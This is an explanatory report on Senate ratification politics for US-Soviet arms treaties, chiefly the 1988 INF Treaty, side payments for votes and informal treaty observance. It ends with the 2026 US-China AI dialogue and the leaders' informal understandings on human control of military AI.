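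Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, was the treaty's main opponent in the Senate. When hearings opened in January 1988, he complained that the treaty destroyed missiles but not their warheads, which Moscow could aim at the United States again. Officials replied that Washington itself had insisted on keeping the warheads, partly to save scarce nuclear material and partly to hide American designs from Soviet inspectors. Helms also accused Moscow of cheating on its missile numbers, and later claimed that Gorbachev had no authority to sign because he was a party official and not a member of the government.

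*Time* estimated that at most a dozen senators opposed the INF Treaty outright, too few to vote it down, so its opponents needed a killer amendment to defeat it. They could also try to delay it by attaching conditions. *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* (Ericson 1988), a guide for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gave the example of barring Reagan from ratifying the treaty until Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

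The administration took the risk seriously. It sent witnesses to more than 70 hearings and answered over 1,300 written questions, according to a letter from Reagan published by the Reagan Library (1988). Former secretaries of state from both parties testified for the treaty. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable". Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former member of the Committee on the Present Danger, had doubts about the terms but thought that rejecting the treaty would convince Europeans that the United States had become ungovernable.

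That spring the Foreign Relations Committee approved the INF Treaty by 17 votes to 2, compared with only 9 to 6 for SALT II in 1979.

The full Senate then spent eight days on the text and rejected ten amendments, none of which won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. The last, from Helms, would have let either country withdraw if the other gave false information about its missiles. It won nine votes by Voteview's count and ten by the newspaper's. Helms admitted defeat to reporters that day.

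Ernest Hollings, a conservative Democrat from South Carolina, did slightly better that evening, after the Senate had moved on to the resolution of approval. He wanted to exempt cruise missiles with conventional explosives because he thought banning them would increase the Soviet bloc's advantage in conventional forces. He lost 69 to 28.

Senators also rejected a proposal that Reagan certify whether Moscow was complying with the Helsinki Accords. They required him only to raise American concerns about human rights with Soviet leaders, a much weaker form of linkage than the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

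Some conservative Republicans were willing to let the debate continue while Reagan met Gorbachev in Moscow, but Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, pushed for a vote before the summit. Howard Baker, who had opposed SALT II as Republican leader in 1979, was now Reagan's chief of staff. Baker looked for a compromise in the Senate and then prepared to take the ratification documents to Moscow.

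When the Senate voted on 27 May, four Republicans opposed the treaty: Helms, Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, Steve Symms of Idaho and Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming. Hollings was the only Democrat to join them. Even optimistic supporters had expected about ten votes against.

### Who decides what a treaty means?

The most serious dispute in the final debate was about the Senate's power to hold a president to its understanding of a treaty. It arose because the Reagan administration had reinterpreted the 1972 ABM Treaty to allow tests for its missile defence programme. The new reading was looser than the one the Senate had approved, and the administration defended it with classified negotiating records that senators had not seen when they voted.

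Senators worried that a later president could do the same to the INF Treaty. They demanded the whole negotiating record, which filled 31 volumes, though probably no senator read it, according to *The Foreign Service Journal*. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who now chaired the Armed Services Committee, also invited Moscow to say if it disagreed with the administration's explanations, and said the Senate could reasonably take silence as agreement.

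In 1979, the Foreign Relations Committee had been more careful about treating Soviet silence as consent. Its staff had advised that Senate reservations to SALT II would bind Moscow unless it objected. A group of Yale professors, including Eugene Rostow of the Committee on the Present Danger, replied that international law was unsettled on the point. The Foreign Relations Committee sided with the professors and decided to require explicit Soviet agreement to any change in either country's obligations.

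In 1988 Democrats on the committee added a condition, named after Joseph Biden of Delaware, to the resolution approving the INF Treaty. Byrd's revised version required presidents to follow the "common understanding" of the treaty that the president and the Senate shared at the time of the vote. Twenty Republicans supported it. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried twice to weaken it and lost 67 to 30 and 64 to 33.

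Reagan ratified the treaty but rejected the condition. In his letter of 10 June, he argued that the Senate could not use a resolution to change the president's constitutional powers. He also warned that a treaty might have one meaning in international law and another in American law. Ericson's conservative guide had been closer to the Democrats' position, since it said that a president must respect an interpretation the Senate writes into its resolution. Reagan added that he did not intend to reinterpret the INF Treaty, so the dispute had no immediate effect on it.

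### Why people might trust a hawk's deal

Voters and most senators know less than the president about whether an agreement is safe, but they can consider what kind of president signed it. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, summarises the usual argument. A dove likes cooperation and might sign a bad agreement, but people infer that a hawk, who dislikes cooperation, would sign only a sound one.

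A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all possible deals are good. A dove signs every good deal and 90 per cent of the bad ones, while a hawk signs 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 deals, the dove signs 50 good and 45 bad, so someone who sees the dove sign a deal can be 53 per cent confident that it is good. The hawk signs 40 good and 5 bad, so someone who sees the hawk sign can be 89 per cent confident.

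More generally, if *p* is the share of possible deals that are good, and a president signs a share *g* of the good ones and a share *b* of the bad ones, the chance that a signed deal is good is *pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The next table shows the same two presidents with different values of *p*, which depends partly on how far the adversary can be trusted.

| Share of possible deals that are good | Confidence in the dove's deal | Confidence in the hawk's deal |
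|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 67% |
| 50% | 53% | 89% |
| 80% | 82% | 97% |

The hawk's deals inspire more confidence than the dove's in every row of the table, but confidence also depends on how reliable the adversary is. People would trust a dove's deal with a reliable adversary (82 per cent) more than a hawk's deal with an unreliable one (67 per cent). The hawk also turns down a fifth of the good deals.

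Hawks may have two other advantages that do not depend on information. Compromise can make a hawk look moderate, which appeals to voters in the centre. A hawk's critics may also have no better candidate. In May 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, predicted that Nixon would have trouble with right-wing Republicans over SALT I, but added that "they have nowhere else to go".

Gerald Ford's Republican critics could vote for Reagan instead in 1976. In 1988 there was no comparable figure to Reagan's right, and he could not run for a third term anyway.

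### What the tests found

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that a dove can also get a treaty approved but has to give more in return. In their mathematical model, the president and a few specialist senators know whether the adversary can be trusted, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. A very dovish president would want to cut weapons even if the other country cheated, so that senator learns little from his signature. The senator learns much more from a hawkish specialist's endorsement. In a made-up example, support from a specialist who endorses 80 per cent of good deals and 10 per cent of bad ones would raise the senator's confidence that the dove's deal is good from 53 to 90 per cent.

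The specialist can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement remains informative even if everyone knows about the bargain, because the specialist would demand more to support an unsafe treaty. Kreps et al. call the extra concessions a dove must make the "ratification premium".

The paper tests the argument on two pairs of agreements, each with one negotiated under a Republican president and one under a Democrat. Nixon's SALT I passed easily, while Carter had to bargain with Nunn over the defence budget to win support for SALT II. George W. Bush's 2002 Moscow Treaty with Russia passed unanimously, despite having no verification system of its own. Barack Obama's 2010 New START treaty had similar limits and new inspections, but it passed by only 71 to 26, after he promised large sums to modernise nuclear weapons.

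These comparisons fit the theory, but other things changed along with the president. As Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 than in 1972, and in 2010 than in 2002. Their model also cannot distinguish a senator who distrusts a dove's judgement from one who wants to deny the other party a success.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran an experiment that can separate the effect of a president's hawkishness from the effect of his party. In April and May 2017, they asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans about a fictional president facing a tense dispute with China in the Arctic in 2027. They randomly described him as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the sample read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half read that he had left policy unchanged.

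The conciliatory move raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for the dove and 12 for the hawk. Mattes and Weeks then told people how China had responded. If China took advantage of the move, both presidents lost approval, but the dove lost more. If China responded well, the hawk gained approval while the dove still lost some. People were more confident that the policy served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they saw the hawk as more moderate.

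This experiment is the best evidence that reputation itself matters, because each person was randomly assigned a president to read about. But it tested a one-sided withdrawal, whereas a treaty binds both countries and may include inspections, so people have other reasons to feel safe. Senators also know far more about a real president than a survey can describe.

Scholars still disagree about when the hawk's advantage applies. Before Donald Trump met North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought that Trump's hostile record might help him at home. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace*, replied that American politics had become more complicated since Nixon's time.

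Doves may win more concessions from foreign adversaries than hawks do. Clare (2014) argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that an adversary should concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, to help keep the dove in office. Soviet leaders did not consistently follow that logic with Carter. They invaded Afghanistan while SALT II was waiting for a vote.

In *The Politics of Risking Peace*, Schultz (2005) models two distrustful countries that interact twice, with an election in between. In the model, doves are better at getting the other country to cooperate in the short run. But when trust is low and conflict is costly, a moderate hawk is the leader most likely to begin cooperating, and cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when Trump withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

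### Gorbachev's part

Reagan had been a hawk throughout his presidency, but he reached no arms agreement with Moscow until after Gorbachev took power in 1985, so his reputation alone cannot explain why a treaty was reached. Gorbachev replaced hard-line officials, including Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving foreign minister, and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had resisted.

Gorbachev also helped Reagan win American support for the treaty. When he came to Washington to sign it, twice as many Americans had a favourable view of him as an unfavourable one, and 60 per cent agreed that he was different from earlier Soviet leaders. Soviet conduct had repeatedly damaged Carter's case during the SALT II debate, but it helped Reagan's when Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan on 15 May 1988, 12 days before the Senate voted.

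Goldfien argues that the pairing of the two leaders mattered. Reagan needed public trust because he answered to voters and the Senate, while Gorbachev faced no competitive elections, so he could make concessions without first convincing the Soviet public. Gorbachev also seems to have valued Reagan's reputation. Nixon urged him in 1986 to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a softer successor, and in 2004 Gorbachev wrote that Reagan "had the trust of the American people".

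To test his theory, Goldfien compares the end of the Cold War with the peace between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s. Menachem Begin, an elected hawk, made that peace with Anwar Sadat, an unelected dove. The shared pattern is more interesting because the two cases differ in many other ways. But both ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often the same pairing fails or whether an elected dove would have done just as well.

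### How much did party matter?

The next table, drawn from a longer list by Kreps and colleagues, shows the percentage of voting senators in each party who supported each arms treaty.

| Treaty | President who signed | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 83 | 76 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 98 | 98 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan (Republican) | 98 | 91 |
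| START I, 1991 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 98 | 88 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | 100 | 7 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 100 | 100 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 90 | 32 |

Every treaty in the full list that a Republican president had signed won the support of at least 96 per cent of the Democratic senators who voted. Republican support for Democratic presidents' treaties varied much more. A Republican president could therefore start with nearly all the Democrats and add members of his own party, while a Democratic president had to win over Republicans who distrusted the treaty, the president or both.

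Carter could not rely even on fellow Democrats such as Henry Jackson and John Glenn. Jackson died in 1983, and no Democrat of similar standing fought the INF Treaty.

Democrats demanded corrections that Moscow could accept, and then voted for the INF Treaty. Nunn, for example, warned that a badly worded clause might let Moscow keep making a key part of the SS-20, and American negotiators had to return to Geneva to settle the point. *The Foreign Service Journal* suggests that Democrats wanted the treaty but not a triumph for Vice President George Bush, who was running for president that year. In its account, they claimed that the text had flaws only they could fix. The *Los Angeles Times* treats the flaws as real ones that the administration had missed.

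Party support also gives a rough idea of how much Reagan's reputation helped. With 98 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes. The percentages imply that 51 Democrats and 42 Republicans supported it, so Reagan needed only 15 Republicans. If a Democratic president had brought the same treaty to the same Senate and won the same share of Republicans as Kennedy did in 1963, it would have received about 86 votes. With Obama's 2010 share, it would have received about 66, the minimum needed. These shares come from other treaties and decades, and the Senate was much more polarised in 2010. Still, they suggest that a Democrat could probably have won approval for the INF Treaty, though by a smaller margin.

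It is harder to say whether Reagan could have won approval for SALT II in 1979. His reputation might have reassured some Republicans, but he would still have faced the loss of the monitoring posts in Iran, the dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba, and the invasion of Afghanistan.

Comparing only SALT II and the INF Treaty cannot show which of Reagan's advantages mattered most, because the president, the terms, the Soviet leader and the opposition all differed between the two. The INF Treaty's approval does show that the Senate would accept some nuclear treaties with Moscow. The nineteen senators who criticised American military weakness in a letter to Carter in December 1979 wanted more defence spending, which Reagan had provided for seven years by 1988.

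## What did presidents pay for Senate votes, and how did they manage without them?

Presidents whom hawks trusted less than they trusted Reagan had to promise new weapons or more military spending in return for votes. Such promises, made to sceptics on one issue to win their support on another, are called side payments. A president who still lacked the votes could keep to an agreement without the Senate's approval, as the United States did with most of SALT II's limits until 1986.

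### Weapons in exchange for votes

The table includes two treaties from after the Cold War. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, and New START capped American and Russian long-range warheads at 1,550 each, counting only those ready for use.

| Agreement | What the president promised | What he obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Vigorous underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, better monitoring | Approval, 80–19 |
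| SALT I, 1972 | Trident submarine, B-1 bomber | Approval of the ABM Treaty, 88–2, and of the Interim Agreement by both houses |
| SALT II, 1979 | MX missile, defence budget growth of about 4 per cent | No vote |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Modern laboratories and a programme to maintain warheads without testing them | Rejection, 48–51 |
| New START, 2010 | About $85 billion over ten years for warheads and the plants that make them, and over $100 billion for missiles and bombers | Approval, 71–26 |

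The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that President John F. Kennedy accept the four "safeguards" in the table's first row. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* calls these key to the Senate's approval. The Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders then suggested that Kennedy write to them about his nuclear weapons policy to calm senators' fears, which he did in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963). Henry Jackson, who later fought both SALT agreements, was one of the treaty's most important supporters.

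Nixon conceded little to win support for SALT I. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs demanded new weapons in return for their backing, and he agreed to the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway, and Nixon had asked for extra Trident money before he signed the agreements.

Carter had to accept defense spending he did not want in order to win votes for SALT II. He approved full development of the MX missile in June 1979, shortly before signing the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs backed it. Senator Sam Nunn then asked for more. Nunn's opinion mattered because many senators had no time to master the subject. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, said SALT "hurts your head" and that senators looked for a colleague they could trust.

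On 2 August Nunn and two colleagues asked Carter to raise defence spending by at least 4 to 5 per cent after inflation, rather than the 3 per cent he had requested. Carter was unhappy about spending more than the Pentagon wanted, and three senators who favoured arms control had already warned him against adding weapons that the treaty did not cover. He made some concessions in October and announced growth of about 4 per cent on 12 December. But five days later Nunn signed the nineteen senators' letter about American military weakness. Kreps and colleagues think Carter had nearly reached a deal when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, but the letter suggests that Nunn still wanted more.

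Almost all the concessions presidents made for Senate votes were military. A senator who obtained a new submarine could argue that it and the treaty together left the country secure, whereas vouching for the treaty's safety in return for a new dam at home would have persuaded nobody.

### Did the bargains defeat the purpose?

Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, argues that domestic politics deprived arms control of much of its value. Between 1971 and 1980 the United States doubled its deployed nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union tripled its own, although the two governments were negotiating limits for most of that time. The FAS newsletter of February 1979 estimated that, after SALT II ended, both countries would have to cut their arsenals by 5 per cent a year for 23 years to return to their 1972 warhead levels. Those cuts would leave about 31 per cent of the warheads, so the estimate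 implies that the arsenals would more than triple between 1972 and the end of SALT II.

Side payments explain little of that growth. Most of the new American warheads went on Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles, which the United States was already deploying before SALT I. The Trident submarine and the B-1 entered service in the 1980s.

The need for military support probably did more damage by discouraging presidents from seeking stricter limits. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but the Joint Chiefs opposed this and he thought the Senate would not approve a full ban without their support. The National Security Archive concludes that the partial ban helped both countries develop weapons, because it made underground tests routine. Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on multiple warheads in SALT I, partly because they thought the Pentagon would demand too much in return for its support,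 though Kissinger blamed Moscow for the lack of serious talks. Multiple warheads later gave Soviet heavy missiles the power that alarmed Paul Nitze.

Defenders of these bargains argue that without a treaty, the United States might have bought the same weapons and gained no limits on Soviet ones. SALT II supports this argument, since the Senate never voted on it but defence spending still rose sharply and Reagan deployed the MX. Moscow also does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Barack Obama promised, and may have cared more about predicting American forces than about shrinking them.

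The bargains took back much of what the treaties gave people who wanted fewer weapons or smaller budgets. They did less harm to the goal of setting limits that each country could check. New START restored inspections that had lapsed in December 2009, and spending more on American warheads did not undo that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* criticized the treaty for not requiring either country to destroy a single warhead, but still called its approval "a victory for common sense".

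### Keeping limits without a treaty vote

The 1972 Interim Agreement was an executive agreement, a deal with a foreign government that the president does not submit as a treaty, and it needed only simple majorities in Congress. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to favour this route as the parties move further apart, because winning two-thirds of the Senate becomes harder.

A political declaration needs no vote in Congress, but it has no legal force. The Helsinki Accords, which Ford signed, were a political declaration, and an understanding with China on AI could be one too. Before the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union each declared that they would keep to it while they negotiated SALT II.

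The two governments also observed treaties that the Senate had not approved. By 1979 they had kept underground tests within the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit for several years, even though the Foreign Relations Committee had not taken up the treaty. The FAS newsletter predicted that SALT II could survive a Senate defeat in the same way, at least for a time, because it prohibited little that either country wanted to do. It added that a president would need only a majority in Congress to block funding for weapons that broke the limits.

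Carter postponed the Senate debate on SALT II in January 1980. International law already barred both countries from doing anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless they made clear that they would not join it. According to Atomic Archive, Carter announced later that year that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 Reagan promised not to "undercut" the SALT agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint.

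Reagan kept this promise for four years, even after accusing Moscow of breaking its own. He said the Soviet Union had tested a second new type of land-based missile, the SS-25, when SALT II allowed only one. Moscow called the SS-25 an improved version of an old missile. Reagan also said Soviet engineers were encoding test data that the United States needed for verification. In June 1985 he decided that mutual restraint still served American interests, and he agreed to dismantle an older missile submarine when a new Trident went to sea.

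Reagan changed his mind on 26 May 1986, five months after the treaty would have expired. He said the Soviet Union had neither kept its commitments nor shown any readiness for truly mutual restraint, so the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. He still expected no appreciable growth in the number of American weapons, and said that if the threat did not change much, the United States would deploy no more launchers, bombers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union. That November the Air Force exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,320 by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

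Informal observance therefore kept most of SALT II's ceilings in place for about six years. But the Soviet Union never made the cut to 2,250 launchers and bombers that the treaty would have required, and Reagan could end the arrangement with a statement. A president can also withdraw from a ratified treaty, as Donald Trump did from the INF Treaty, but that treaty had lasted three decades.

### Bringing senators into the talks

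Some senators thought the Senate would approve more treaties if its members followed the negotiations from the start. Carter's administration had tried this on a small scale. Platt describes how it invited members of Congress to Geneva and briefed a group of 23 senators organised by Alan Cranston, most of whom did not sit on the main committees. Several became the treaty's best defenders. The visits also led to practical changes, such as an agreed count of each country's weapons, which Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, had wanted.

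Giving senators access to the negotiations could also backfire. When several influential senators visited Geneva in the spring of 1978, Paul Warnke, the chief negotiator, and his deputy were away. A State Department official who knew the technical details could not explain what they meant for policy, and some of the senators went home more worried.

On 3 January 1985 the Senate unanimously approved a resolution by Bob Dole, the Republican leader, and Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, calling for a permanent group of observers at arms talks. Dole and Byrd announced the members the next day in *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985). The members could join American delegations, question negotiators in private and meet Soviet officials informally. Byrd argued that most senators had previously learned about a treaty only after negotiators had finished it. By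 then the Senate had left three treaties with Moscow unapproved, including SALT II.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* wrongly says that every original member of the group voted for the INF Treaty in 1988. Its own list of members includes Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican and one of the five senators who voted against the treaty. The other members may well have supported it even without the group. As the article notes, the group was most active when both parties valued arms control, so the group's influence is hard to measure.

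### The votes of 1999 and 2010

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and sent it to the Senate the following year. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* lists what he offered sceptics, including modern laboratories and a research programme to keep warheads reliable without testing. On 13 October 1999 the treaty failed to win even a simple majority. All the Democrats who voted yes or no supported it, but only 7 per cent of Republicans did. Bower (2008) reports that people considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

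In 1963, by contrast, 76 per cent of Republicans had voted for Kennedy's test ban. Partisanship was only part of the reason for the change. Kennedy could promise the military more underground tests, the safeguard that the Joint Chiefs had put first, but Clinton could not because his treaty banned them.

The vote on START II is better evidence that the signer's party mattered. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had signed this treaty with Russia to reduce long-range weapons. In 1996, with Clinton in office, 91 per cent of Republican senators voted for it. Three years later, nearly all Republican senators rejected the treaty that Clinton had signed. The two treaties were very different, but the comparison at least shows that Republicans had not turned against every arms agreement.

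Also in 1999, Trent Lott, the Republican leader, replaced the observer group with a National Security Working Group, which covered missile defence and export controls as well. It did little under George W. Bush, but the Obama administration used it to brief senators during the New START talks in 2009 and 2010.

The administration's main target was Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had led the campaign against the test ban in 1999. Officials contacted him at least 30 times. Kyl said his position would depend on the budget for the nuclear weapons complex, and in May 2010 the administration presented a ten-year, $80 billion plan. Much of this was existing spending, and the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* puts the increase at $10 billion.

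Republicans gained six Senate seats that November, and a Senate staff member said that "the price for New START just went up". Obama added $4.1 billion, but Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year. One weakness of side payments is that a senator can always ask for more after the president has signed. Kyl also used the working group to look for faults in the treaty. Early access, which observers had hoped would build trust, also gave a determined opponent better information.

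Obama left the money in place and turned to other Republicans for support. Bob Corker of Tennessee became his most important supporter, and the administration also recruited Republicans who had served earlier presidents, including Brent Scowcroft. The Senate accepted two of Kyl's amendments on modernisation and another from John McCain on missile defence, but both men still voted against the treaty.

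The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 with six votes more than it needed. Thirteen Republicans supported it, and only four of them belonged to the working group. The 26 votes against it were the most against any nuclear arms treaty with Moscow that the Senate had approved. Seven years earlier, the Senate had unanimously approved George W. Bush's similar Moscow Treaty, though some of the opposition to New START may have reflected real doubts about Russia, which had invaded Georgia in 2008.

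## What does the American politics of AI talks with China look like in late 2026?

President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and set up official talks on AI. Nothing they have agreed about AI is a treaty, so none of it has gone to the Senate. Congress has turned instead to exports of advanced computer chips, which it can restrict by law. In early December its leaders were preparing to add three chip bills to the annual defence authorization act. The loudest critics in Congress have attacked chip sales and trade concessions more than the AI talks.

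### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and says the discussion drifted into politics and trade. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese diplomats complained about American export controls on AI chips. He led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, so he was well informed but also had a reason to blame Beijing for the poor result.

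Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no formal agreement, and neither made the policy conditional on the other's promise.

Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic did not release the model publicly, but let selected organisations use it to strengthen their defences. None was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for the talks.

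Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue".

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) promised a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Other parts of the American government were less friendly. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. In a memo, Trump's science adviser had also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

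Specialists disagreed about how much the summit achieved. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that it produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* gave more weight to the new institutions for consultation. The value of those institutions would depend on how officials later used them.

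### Two texts from Washington

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI therefore entered the official agenda through the same channel as tariffs.

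After the visit each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both. They match on the substance:

- **A dialogue:** The two countries would exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of the technology.
- **An incident channel:** They would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

The wording differed in two places. The American text promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text used "AI" throughout.

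Neither government presented AI as the summit's main topic. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh. It also says the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

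The Chinese government welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Commentators in China had been more suspicious in July, when Asia Times (2026) found state media and other writers arguing that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American restrictions, whatever the talks produced.

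### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told a New York audience that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

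Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

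The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

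The first of these promises would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the third might cover only the order to start a campaign. Bessent did not define "major" or explain how much a human would have to do. Xi's call for human control fits all three promises, so it does not show which one he accepted.

Even the narrowest version would go beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. McGuire had predicted before the Beijing summit that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", because neither country would give up AI's advantages in any other military field. Bessent's account is only weak evidence against that prediction, because a loose promise of human involvement may not require either military to give up anything.

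It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. In the remarks Reuters reported after the summit, Bessent described what the two leaders had agreed to but did not mention a separate meeting of officials.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was treating the summit mainly as a setting for their meeting. The main unfinished business is trade. The two governments have proposed cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of imports in each direction, and Reuters expected them to settle those cuts and the future of a tariff truce in Miami.

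### What the Senate has not been asked to approve

The AI understandings of 2026 are all political declarations, like the Helsinki Accords. Some appear in summaries each government wrote separately, and others in interviews Trump and Bessent gave afterwards.

This form suits what the two governments have agreed so far. The 1961 law requiring a treaty or legislation for cuts in American armaments does not seem to apply, because exchanging test methods and opening an alert channel do not reduce any weapons. A detailed ban on certain autonomous weapons would be a harder case.

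It also gives senators no text to amend or vote against. They can question officials at hearings, pass resolutions, or legislate on related subjects such as chips. Trump's successor could also drop the dialogue without asking them.

### What analysts want from the talks

American analysts with different views on China often agree that the two governments should talk about AI. They disagree mainly about what the talks should produce.

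MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, want regular contact between technical experts and no bargaining. They would start with a short list of dangers:

- AI models that help people carry out cyberattacks;
- models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create or use; and
- unreliable models that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

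Experts would compare how they test for and reduce these dangers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another research organisation, calls this approach "parallel" action. Each country adopts precautions because it thinks they are sensible, without asking for anything in return, so neither has to verify that the other is keeping a bargain.

The approach can spread precautions that a country would want anyway, such as better tests, but it cannot produce those that a country would accept only if its rival did the same, such as delaying a powerful model. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit for now, and would consider "red lines" only after the two sides had built some trust. The industry analyst Paul Triolo is more ambitious, and thinks the dialogue could become a way to manage crises, with agreed limits on AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation.

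McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more hostile to Beijing but eventually wants a stronger agreement than the Brookings writers do. His argument runs as follows:

1. China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks it can catch up, so it will not accept real limits.
2. Chinese firms depend on American computing power. Tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months.
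3. A China that was falling further behind, and feared American AI, would have more reason to want limits on both countries.
4. China would then be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models would detect cheating.

He therefore supports a dialogue confined to safety, alongside "maximum pressure" on chips.

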